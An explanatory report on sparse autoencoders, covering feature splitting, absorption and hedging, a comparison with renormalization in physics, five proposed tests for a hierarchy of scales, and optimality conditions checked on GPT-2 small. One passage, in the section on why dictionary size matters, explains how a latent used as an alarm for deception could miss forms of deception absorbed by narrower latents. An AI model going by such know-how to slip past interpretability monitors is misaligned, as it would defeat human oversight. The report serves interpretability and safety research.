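# Feature splitting and nested sparse autoencoders as a hierarchy of scales

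## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a larger one. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, the dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or the names of cities. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and larger dictionaries tend to have narrower entries, an effect called feature splitting. Nested, or "Matryoshka", SAEs are a newer design that trains small dictionaries inside a large one, so that the large one contains both broad and narrow entries. This resembles the hierarchies of scale in physics, where a gas can be described by its molecules or, more coarsely, by its temperature and pressure. It is an open question whether the resemblance is more than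 a product of how SAEs are trained.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron, but in others, such as the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to), the numbers don't correspond to individual neurons.

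Reading a model's neurons one by one mostly fails to show what the model keeps track of. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with 512 neurons in its one neuron layer. One of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Past that number the directions overlap, and reading off one of them picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few of the properties are present at any one token. Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, though. In *Feature Superposition in Neural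 Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that perpendicular directions also produce mixed neurons if they don't line up with the neuron axes.

In this report, a feature is a property that the network represents, and a latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, with its own firing rule and direction. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or nothing the network uses. Much of the early literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without evidence that each latent captures a feature.

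### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries and $n$ for the number of latents. The encoder turns $x$ into $n$ latent activations,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i w_i .$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The decoder direction of latent $i$ is $w_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Suppose that only latents 12 and 807 fire on some token, with strengths 3 and 0.5. The rebuilt vector is then $b_{\text{dec}} + 3w_{12} + 0.5w_{807}$, and an analyst has two items to interpret instead of several hundred numbers. To find out what latent 12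 means, the analyst looks at the passages where it fires most strongly.

The dictionary normally has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so many combinations of latents could reconstruct the same $x$. The problem becomes solvable only when few latents are allowed to be active. Some algorithms search for the sparsest combination more thoroughly than a single encoder layer can. Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided them because they worried that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot read. An encoder about as powerful as one of the network's own layers seemed safer, although Shi and colleagues note that this argument has not been tested empirically.

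The standard training loss has two terms, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction, and the penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a chosen constant $\lambda$, rewards sparsity. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slope of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The sum is used instead. However, an SAE could halve every $z_i$ and double the length of every $w_i$, which would halve the penalty without making the SAE any sparser, so the decoder directions are usually required to have length one. Even then, the penalty pushes activations below their proper size, because a smaller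 activation always reduces it.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted this older rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The loss is the squared error plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. Because $k$ is fixed in advance, a full stop gets as many latents as a difficult technical term. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary by token. In one of their SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so that a token's activations don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. A third variant, the JumpReLU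 SAE, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

TopK rules make it easier to compare dictionaries of different sizes, because $n$ can change while the number of active latents stays fixed. Under the ordinary sparsity penalty, both can change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small with the same penalty, and the average number of active latents was 35 in the smallest dictionary and 44 in the largest.

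### What the usual measurements record

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, $n$. It ranges from 512 to 16 million in the studies above. Some latents never fire, so the SAE uses fewer than $n$. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. Width is also not a count of features. In the release notes for Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, Google DeepMind warns that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

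L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. To match latents across two dictionaries, researchers compare the latents' decoder directions. A cosine similarity near 1 means that two latents add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction, and a value near 0 means that their contributions are unrelated.

Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. It is one minus the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Downstream loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the remaining layers run on it. Papers often convert this into "loss recovered", the share of the loss increase from deleting the activation altogether that the reconstruction avoids. This share can make an SAE look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer's activations increases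 the loss so much. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

A direction can have high variance but little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, barely changed the output.

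Good scores on all of these would still not show that the latents match the network's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent per token could assign a separate latent to every point in activation space. It would reconstruct perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but its latents would be uninformative. Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but enlarging one moves it towards the limit as well as towards finer detail.

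### Splitting, absorption, composition and hedging

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

Absorption, which is harder to notice, involves a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. The broad latent survives but stops firing on cases that a narrower latent has taken over. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", because the direction of the latent for "short" already includes the begins-with-S direction. One latent then fires instead of two, which lowers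 the sparsity penalty.

Composition merges independent features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary has room for nine, one for each pairing, and would use only one for a blue square, but the nine contain no information that the six lack.

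In hedging, an SAE whose dictionary is too small to separate correlated features mixes them into one latent. The simplest example in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) is an SAE with one latent for a parent feature and its child. The latent ought to point along the parent's direction, but it points somewhere between the parent alone and the two combined, because reconstructing both features slightly wrong gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one correctly and missing the other.

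Shrinking a dictionary to remove absorption therefore makes hedging more likely, and enlarging it to remove hedging leaves more room for absorption and composition.

### Why the size of the dictionary matters

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, aims in part to make an inventory of what a network represents. Leask and colleagues say the units of such an inventory should be canonical, meaning unique (no rival list does as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). An inventory is not canonical if its entries change with the number of entries allowed, and feature splitting seems to be a change of this kind.

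Feature splitting does not necessarily undermine SAEs. Bricken and colleagues, who reported splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, grouped in clusters of similar ones. A small dictionary would then represent the same features less specifically. If that is right, there is no single correct dictionary size $n$, and a small dictionary is a legitimate summary of a large one. If it is wrong, a question such as "how many features does this model have for medical text?" can be answered only for a particular dictionary size, and the answer partly reflects that choice.

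Dictionary size can affect how well a latent works for monitoring. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that seems to track deception and sets an alarm on it. In a small dictionary, the latent may also include parts of other features that tend to occur alongside deception. In a large one, a narrower latent may have taken over a particular kind of deception, which the alarm would then miss. Chanin and colleagues warn in *A is for Absorption* that latents may be unreliable classifiers of bias or deceptive behaviour. A dependable hierarchy would help a lot, since the auditor could monitor the broad latent and check the narrower ones for detail.

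### Where the levels might come from

When a broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrow ones in a large dictionary, the network itself may have both broad and narrow features, which the larger dictionary separates and the smaller one blurs together. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to bring the physics of scale into interpretability, and they describe dictionary size in terms of cutoffs. A trained network resolves structure in its data only down to some finest level, its implicit cutoff. Dictionary size is an explicit cutoff, which the analyst imposes, and a good explicit cutoff respects the implicit one. Their example is a latent for scientists that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which they compare to distinctions that appear in physics at higher resolution. They also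 doubt that any single setting such as dictionary size is the network's natural scale. The levels could therefore be real even if dictionary size is a poor measure of them.

The levels may instead come from the text. Writing about mathematics divides into algebra and geometry whether or not a network uses the division, and activations inherit the correlations of the text that produced them. To control for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model and trained an SAE on the scrambled version. Many of the resulting latents fired on single tokens, and others fired on arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. This is decent evidence that interpretable latents depend partly on the trained network, but the control did not test levels. A more direct check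 would be to measure whether narrow latents under one parent have different effects on the model's output. An SAE is trained on activations without any information about what later layers do with them, so the text alone can't account for such differences.

The remaining possibility is that the levels come from the training objective. The loss rewards specific latents, so larger dictionaries might produce finer levels from almost any activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that splitting is not evidence against hierarchies in the network, because dictionary learning inevitably splits them. This also weakens the case for inferring the network's hierarchies from the dictionary, since the splitting would happen however the network used the broad level. The concern is stronger for nested SAEs because their loss requires a usable small dictionary. As Shi and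 colleagues point out, the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance.

These readings can be true at the same time. Absorption, for instance, occurs only when the activations contain a real parent feature and a real child feature, and the sparsity penalty then misplaces the boundary between them.

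## What would make dictionaries of different sizes a hierarchy of scales

Broad and narrow latents could come from the network, the text or the training objective, but none of these origins would by itself make them scales in the physicist's sense. In physics, a rule computes the coarse description from the fine one, and anyone can check what the rule preserves. Two SAEs of different sizes come with no such rule. The physics can be used to identify what one would have to check before calling them scales.

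### Coarse-graining a row of magnets

The usual example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a row or grid of sites, each with a spin $S_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Neighbouring spins tend to match, and a number $K$, the coupling, sets how strong this tendency is. For a row of spins, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to $\exp(K\sum_i S_i S_{i+1})$. Heating the magnet lowers $K$.

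In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed describing a grid of spins in blocks. His procedure divides the grid into squares of four spins and replaces each square with one block spin that stands for their average. It then shrinks the grid so that neighbouring block spins sit one unit apart. The last step is to find a new coupling $K'$ that makes the smaller grid behave as the original did over long distances. Averaging out the detail is called coarse-graining, and shrinking the grid is called rescaling. Renormalization means repeating the whole procedure, and after two rounds one-sixteenth of the variables remain.

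On a grid, the new coupling is only an approximation. On a row, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, carry out the step exactly by summing over every second spin instead of averaging blocks. Take three neighbours and add up the two possibilities for the middle one:

$$\sum_{S_2=\pm 1} e^{K S_2 (S_1+S_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(S_1+S_3)\big).$$

The result is $2\cosh 2K$ when the outer spins agree and $2$ when they differ. A direct coupling $K'$ between the outer spins gives the same ratio if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which rearranges to

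$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K .$$

The surviving spins behave exactly as they did before, but the coupling between neighbours is weaker. If the coupling starts at $K=1$, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 over four steps. By then one spin in 16 is left, and neighbours hardly affect each other. The coupling shrinks this way from any finite starting value, so a long row of spins has no magnetism on a large scale.

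*Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) writes the rule for many couplings as $\mathbf{K}' = \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{K})$. A fixed point is a set of couplings that the rule leaves unchanged. The row has fixed points only at zero and infinite coupling. A two-dimensional grid has another in between, at the critical temperature, where patches of agreeing spins come in every size. These sizes range from a centimetre down to less than a millionth of a centimetre, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Kenneth Wilson. Wilson turned Kadanoff's idea into a method of calculation that split the problem of many sizes into a sequence of simpler ones.

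Near a fixed point, a small change to a coupling is relevant if it grows as the procedure repeats and irrelevant if it shrinks. If each step multiplies lengths by $\delta L$, it multiplies a small deviation by $\delta L^{\,d-x}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $x$ is an exponent that depends on the kind of deviation. Deviations are therefore relevant when $x<d$ and irrelevant when $x>d$. On a two-dimensional grid whose lengths double at each step, a deviation with $x=3$ halves every time and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Because so much detail fades in this way, very different materials can have the same large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. For example, Efrati and colleagues note that the Ising model of a magnet also describes a liquid turning into a gas.

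### When it is safe to discard detail

A cutoff is the finest detail that a description keeps. On a grid it is the distance between neighbouring spins, and it grows with each step. The important question is whether anything below the cutoff can still disturb what happens above it. In a system with separation of scales, it can do so only by a bounded amount. Write $c$ for the coarse variables, $f$ and $f'$ for any two allowed settings of the fine detail, and $X$ for the quantity of interest. The condition is

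$$|X(c,f) - X(c,f')| \le \varepsilon ,$$

with the tolerance $\varepsilon$ stated in advance. Greenspan and colleagues regard this as the key property for AI safety. With it, an auditor who had accounted for the coarse features would know how much harm could hide in the rest.

Not every way of discarding detail has this property. Removing every second spin works on a row, but on a two-dimensional grid the exact description has many couplings between distant spins. A physicist can delete those by hand, but the description then no longer gives exact answers. The choice of grouping matters even on a row. Singh and Singh treat a row whose couplings alternate between two values, $K_1$ and $K_2$. Keeping every second spin leaves a single coupling, with $\tanh K' = \tanh K_1 \tanh K_2$. The free energy is still right, but there are no longer two couplings to follow to a fixed point. Keeping every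 third spin gives another alternating row, so the analysis can continue.

### From spins to dictionaries

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two places where coarse-graining might occur. In implicit renormalization, the network itself does the coarse-graining, during training or while running. Their clearest case is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step, settling the overall composition before the textures. Language models are a looser case because topic and speaker stay stable over long stretches of text, while grammar changes from word to word. In explicit renormalization, an analyst applies a coarse-graining tool to the trained network. SAEs belong here, along with clustering neurons or keeping only the strongest directions in a matrix.

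The "scientist" latent that splits into latents for individual scientists is an example of the explicit kind, and the comparison with higher resolution fairly describes what an analyst sees. It is less clear what would correspond to the rule $\mathcal{R}$.

Coarse-graining discards detail, whereas enlarging a dictionary adds it. Reading the series of dictionaries from large to small easily fixes this mismatch. Physics also offers a version of the reverse direction, as Greenspan and colleagues describe work that treats statistical inference as renormalization run backwards, with each new piece of data adding detail to a model. The harder problem is that the small dictionary is not computed from the large one. Each SAE trains from scratch on the same activations, so any relation between the two has to be discovered afterwards. A nested SAE comes closer, because its small dictionary is part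 of its large one. But dropping the later latents leaves the earlier ones unchanged, whereas in physics the remaining couplings change to compensate for what was removed.

Greenspan and colleagues class dictionary size, along with learning rate and the amount of training data, as a control parameter, a setting that helps determine which regime a system is in, and not as a direction for coarse-graining. Temperature plays a similar part in the Ising model, where raising it gives a different magnet, while grouping spins into blocks gives a coarser description of the same magnet. Greenspan and colleagues expect the network's natural scale, if it has a single one, to combine several measurable quantities, such as the length of text a feature depends on. Physical quantities also have units that show how to rescale them, but the numbers inside a network have no units, and the principle that would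 replace them is unknown.

SAEs also use a different criterion for choosing what to keep. An SAE keeps whatever helps reconstruct its input activation. A physics method called real-space mutual information takes a patch of a system, ignores a buffer zone around it, and looks for the summary of the patch that carries the most information about everything beyond the buffer. This discards detail that matters only locally, however large it is. The nearest equivalent for a network would be to keep whatever affects later layers and the output. The two criteria have led to different results before. An early paper likened training restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network, to renormalization, but later work found that without extra assumptions these networks don't always recover the large-scale features that physicists look for.

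The five tests below restate these requirements so that they can be checked with experiments on SAEs. The tests are a working standard drawn from this literature, and Greenspan and colleagues do not propose them in this form.

### Test 1: coarse latents are functions of fine ones

A block spin depends only on the spins in its block. Similarly, the latents that fire in the large dictionary should determine which ones fire in the small one. The function relating them has to be simple, such as "the broad latent fires whenever any of these eight narrow ones does". Finding a complicated function would show little, because one will usually exist. The latents of a good large dictionary almost determine the activation, and the small SAE computes its latents from the activation.

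A small and a large dictionary qualify as a hierarchy of scales if each broad latent in the small one can be predicted from a small, fixed group of narrow latents in the large one, on text that wasn't used to choose the groups. They don't qualify if broad latents often fire when no latent in their group does, or if the groups have to change from one kind of text to another. Absorption doesn't necessarily disqualify them. For example, the large dictionary's begins-with-S latent might not fire on "short", but the group can still match the small dictionary's begins-with-S latent if it includes the latent for "short".

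This test is easy to pass, though. The dictionaries of colours and shapes pass it even though the larger one adds no detail, since "blue" fires whenever blue square, blue circle or blue triangle does. Each latent in the larger dictionary also has two parents, a colour and a shape, so the result isn't a tree.

### Test 2: the levels recur across training runs and methods

The counterpart of universality is stability under small changes in data, random initialisation or architecture. Greenspan and colleagues write that effective features and their order of relevance should not change wildly under such changes, but that nothing guarantees this for neural networks. The grouping, and what follows from it, ought to recur more than the individual latents. In physics, the critical Ising model has pairs of equivalent descriptions where the same smoothing procedure looks local in one and non-local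 in the other.

It would be evidence for a hierarchy if SAEs with different random starts, and methods with different objectives, placed the same narrow features under the same broad ones far more often than expected by chance. Groupings that change with the random seed would be evidence against it. Agreement only among methods that share an objective would be weaker evidence against it.

That last condition bears on an argument in the appendix to Greenspan and colleagues' paper. Matching pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a loop that picks the latent that best explains the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. The latents picked early tend to be coarser. The small dictionaries inside nested SAEs also learn coarse features, and finer ones appear as the width grows. Greenspan and colleagues conclude that this agreement strengthens the case for a coarse-to-fine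 organisation intrinsic to the network's representations. It strengthens the case only slightly, because both methods minimise squared error with a limited number of latents, and in both, the features that remove the most error come first.

A method with no reconstruction objective would be a better check. PIRAMID, a follow-up research programme from the same group, looks for directions in a network's weights that strongly affect its output, without assuming sparsity. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, one such method found directions that matched independently specified grammar features more closely than a standard analysis of the activations did. This shows that the method can find features, but not whether it finds the same levels as an SAE.

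### Test 3: splitting has a natural stopping point or gaps

If a network resolves its data only down to some finest level, a growing dictionary should eventually run out of real distinctions to represent. Evidence for a hierarchy of scales would be ranges of dictionary size over which the latents barely change, separated by sizes at which many split at once, or a size beyond which new latents only duplicate old ones. These sizes should be roughly the same under different training settings. Evidence against a hierarchy would be steady splitting at every size, down to latents for single tokens in single contexts.

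A plateau may show only that training has stopped working. For example, if most of the latents added to a dictionary never fire, the network may still have features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

Failing this test would also be less damaging than failing the others. Renormalization is most powerful at a critical point, where there are no gaps and no preferred length. A network's features could likewise form a true hierarchy with no special sizes. An analyst would then be choosing where to cut a continuum, and would look for a regular pattern across sizes, such as a power law, as evidence of the hierarchy. PIRAMID has built synthetic data of this sort, in which the sizes of clusters of data points follow a power law and a known taxonomy generates the target values. If an SAE showed clear gaps on a network trained on such data, that would suggest the gaps came from the SAE.

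### Test 4: a coarse dictionary predicts behaviour within a stated error

To test for separation of scales in a network, we can choose a behaviour $X$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, hold the coarse latents fixed, vary the fine detail, and check whether the largest change in $X$ stays within $\varepsilon$. It is easier to run the network on the small dictionary's reconstruction and measure the average loss, but an average can hide a rare input on which the fine detail greatly changes the network's behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues want bounds that cover improbable and catastrophic cases, although they think a probabilistic bound is more achievable.

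The coarse dictionary passes if the largest change in $X$ stays below $\varepsilon$, even on inputs found by searching for failures. It fails if the fine latents can change $X$ by more than $\varepsilon$ while the coarse latents stay the same. The tolerance has to be set before the test, because any dictionary passes if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

A taxonomy can pass test 1 and fail test 4, as the scientist example shows. If the coarse latent fires exactly when the Einstein, Turing or Goeppert-Mayer latent does, it is an exact function of the fine latents and passes test 1 perfectly. Suppose $X$ is the probability that the network gives to "Ulm" after "was born in", and that it is 0.9 for Einstein and close to zero for the other two. The coarse latent has the same value in all three cases, so if the names are equally common, the best prediction from it is about 0.3, which is wrong by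 about 0.6 for Einstein. For a different behaviour, such as whether "who" or "which" follows the name and a comma, the coarse latent would predict almost as well as the fine ones. A category of "names containing the letter E" would also pass test 1 but would be useless for nearly every behaviour. A dictionary therefore passes test 4 only relative to a particular behaviour, as with relevance in Greenspan and colleagues' account.

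A failure also doesn't prove that the network has no levels. The analyst may have coarse-grained in the wrong direction, put the cutoff in the wrong place, or ranked features by a measure that doesn't fit the computation. Physics also has dangerously irrelevant quantities, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale result.

### Test 5: the network's computation uses the coarse features

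A coarse latent could predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. For example, a "scientist" latent might track what texts about scientists have in common while later layers use the individual names. A dictionary could likewise pass the earlier tests because of statistical patterns in the text. Greenspan and colleagues warn that SAEs may capture predictive proxies instead of the causal structure of the computation.

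To find out whether the network uses a broad feature, we have to change that feature alone and see whether later layers respond the same way whichever child feature is present. Suppose that removing "scientist" makes words such as "laboratory" less likely by a similar amount after Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and that swapping one name for another doesn't change this effect. The network would then appear to be using the broad feature. If the effect differed from name to name, so that the child latents explained all of it, the broad latent would be a convenient label for a group that the network handles one member at a time.

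This test can also follow the computation from layer to layer. Greenspan and colleagues describe an approach that counts a coarse level as self-contained if adding the fine detail would not improve predictions of its future. The overall magnetisation of a magnet can qualify, for example. For a network, the test would be whether the coarse latents at one layer predict those at a later layer as well as the full large dictionary does. If adding the fine latents made the prediction much better, the coarse level would depend on detail that it leaves out.

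## What the mathematics of sparse coding predicts

Those tests need a trained network, but we can check without one whether the training objective alone causes splitting. An SAE's loss is a formula, and a case with two features is small enough to work out by hand.

### Dogs and labradors

Suppose a network has a two-level hierarchy in which a direction $f_1$ represents "dog" and a perpendicular direction $f_2$ represents "labrador", both of length one. Ten percent of tokens are about dogs, and a fifth of those are about labradors. The activation is $f_1$ on a token about a poodle, $f_1+f_2$ on a token about a labrador, and zero on the other 90% of tokens.

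A faithful dictionary has one latent along $f_1$, which fires on every dog, and one along $f_2$, which fires on every labrador. It reconstructs every token perfectly. The dog latent is active on 10% of tokens and the labrador latent on 2%, so L0 is 0.12. Both fire with strength 1, so the L1 term (the sum of latent activations, averaged over tokens, which the standard penalty multiplies by $\lambda$) is also 0.12.

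Now suppose the dog latent does not fire on labradors and the labrador latent points along $f_1+f_2$. Decoder directions have length one, so the new direction is $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the latent has to fire with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is still perfect. The dog latent now fires on 8% of tokens and the labrador latent on 2%, so L0 falls to 0.10. The L1 penalty falls to $0.08 + 0.02 \times 1.41$, or about 0.108. The loss is lower for any positive $\lambda$, and dictionary size does not explain the difference, since both dictionaries have two latents. The second dictionary has no latent that fires on all dogs, although the network has that feature.

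In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove the general version. They take two perpendicular features, the child occurring only with the parent, and a family of dictionaries indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On a labrador token, the dog latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the labrador latent adds $f_2+\delta f_1$. The total is $f_1+f_2$ whatever $\delta$ is, so reconstruction never suffers. The sparsity cost is

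$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. For the dogs this is $0.12-0.02\,\delta$. It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent can move from the faithful dictionary to full absorption without ever going uphill.

The proof ends at 0.10 instead of 0.108 because Chanin and colleagues let the labrador latent's decoder direction grow longer than one. The conclusion also holds with the length fixed at one, since the L1 penalty on a labrador token is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. A penalty on L0, the number of active latents, falls only when absorption is complete, because the dog latent still fires, however weakly, until $\delta$ reaches 1.

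The proof assumes that both features always have strength 1 and that the child never appears without the parent, and it covers only one family of dictionaries. If "dog" and "labrador" varied in strength independently, a merged latent could not match both strengths, and the dog latent would have to supply the rest. Still, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

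*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to a related property of the loss, which scores sparsity one sample at a time and so doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent on labradors as on poodles. The paper adds a training term for consistency across samples and reports much less splitting and absorption, with no drop in reconstruction quality. If that result holds up, the activations alone don't determine the amount of splitting, because changing the loss changes it.

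### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the restriction to two features and makes no assumption about how the data arose. Dorrell studies an idealised problem without an encoder, in which each token's latent activations can be any non-negative numbers. The loss is still squared error plus an L1 penalty, and decoder directions still have length one. Dorrell derives conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change to it lowers the loss.

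Write $u_j^{[i]}$ for the strength of latent $j$ on token $i$ divided by its average strength over all tokens. Choose one latent, $d$, and collect the tokens on which it is off. Each of these tokens is a point whose coordinates are the values of $u$ for all the latents. The condition is

$$1-\cos\theta_d \;\in\; \operatorname{conv}\{\,u^{[i]} : z_d^{[i]}=0\,\},$$

where $\cos\theta_d$ lists the cosine similarities between $d$'s decoder direction and all the others. The right-hand side is the convex hull of the points, meaning every weighted average of them. In words, the other latents have to range widely enough while $d$ is off, and the angles between the directions determine how widely.

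The condition is easier to read for a single pair. Provided that both latents are off on some token, latent $e$ has to satisfy

$$\max_{i:\,z_d^{[i]}=0} u_e^{[i]} \;\ge\; 1-\cos\theta_{de}.$$

Let $d$ be the faithful dog latent and $e$ the faithful labrador latent. Their directions are perpendicular, so the right-hand side is 1. The labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so the left-hand side is 0 and the condition fails. It also fails at any other angle unless the two directions coincide, in which case there is only one latent. A strict parent and its child therefore can't both appear in an optimal dictionary.

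After absorption, the pair satisfies the condition. The dog latent is now off on labrador tokens, where the labrador latent fires at 50 times its average strength, and the condition requires a ratio of only $1-0.71=0.29$. With the roles swapped, the ratio is 12.5, which is also enough.

An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by lowering the parent's activation in proportion to the child's. If the parent is active wherever the child is, this never makes an activation negative, and the child's direction can compensate by including some of the parent's. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, $\delta$ measures the extent of this change. If the child sometimes fires alone, the same change would make the parent's activation negative on those tokens. Preventing that requires raising the parent's activation on every token, which increases the penalty by more than the change reduces it.

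Independent features pass because each one covers its full range while the other is off. Strongly correlated features can also pass if each sometimes fires strongly without the other. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", pass if their directions are perpendicular and some tokens contain none of them. The ideal loss is therefore compatible with a flat list of categories, but not with a list that includes both a category and its members.

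Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into such a list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes latents by the sets of inputs on which they fire, and in its terms the sets that splitting produces barely overlap. For dogs, splitting gives separate latents for labradors, poodles, terriers and so on, while absorption gives one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell accordingly treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category. The latent labelled "dog" in an absorbing dictionary is therefore misnamed, since it fires only on the leftover dogs.

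If a dictionary is too small to include a labrador latent, its dog latent doesn't represent "dog" cleanly either. A companion condition on what the dictionary leaves out forces the dog latent's direction to lean towards "labrador", even though the two directions are perpendicular in the network. This effect resembles hedging.

### Checks on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using web text. On 65,024 tokens of the same kind of text, about 3,700 latents fired often enough to test (on more than 0.5% of tokens), which gives 14 million ordered pairs. None broke the pairwise condition. Including latents that fired on as few as 0.2% of tokens raised the total to 77 million pairs, still without a violation. Dorrell also checked each of the 25 latents closest to failing against sets of up to 100 others, and none failed.

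The pairwise test is lenient, because a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough to pass it. To find out whether an SAE could fail it at all, Dorrell ran the same SAE on activations unlike its training data. On other layers of GPT-2 small, no pairs failed at layers 7 and 9, but 3 failed at layer 10, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. On other text, no pairs failed for English Wikipedia, but some did for French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code.

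Nearly all the failures were hierarchies that don't exist in the training text. One latent responds to foreign words in English prose, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, so a latent for "as" and "like" fires only when it does and appears to be its child. On English web text, the children of such parents fire almost entirely without them. One child fired 2,129 times, and its parent was off for 2,115 of those. On Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary prose. An analyst who built a tree by checking which latents fire only alongside others would therefore get a different tree for each kind of text, and some branches would link unrelated latents.

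The 14 million clean pairs agree with the theory, but they aren't evidence about whether GPT-2 has parent features, because a well-trained SAE would have no strict parent-child pairs either way. So an analyst can't find the network's hierarchy inside one ordinary dictionary, and has to compare dictionaries or change the loss.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy all of them and still be far from optimal. They apply to ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, not to the TopK rule or nested training, and a real encoder adds its own constraints. The tests on GPT-2 covered pairs and a selection of larger sets, not every combination of latents.

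### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Suppose that two latents with different directions fire on the same token. A new latent pointing straight at that token's activation would reconstruct it equally well with less total activity, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. On a labrador token, one latent at strength 1.41 replaces two at strength 1. With an unlimited dictionary, this replacement always lowers the ideal loss, so splitting can continue until every token has its own latent, which minimizes the loss. Dorrell takes this result from earlier work by Bach and colleagues.

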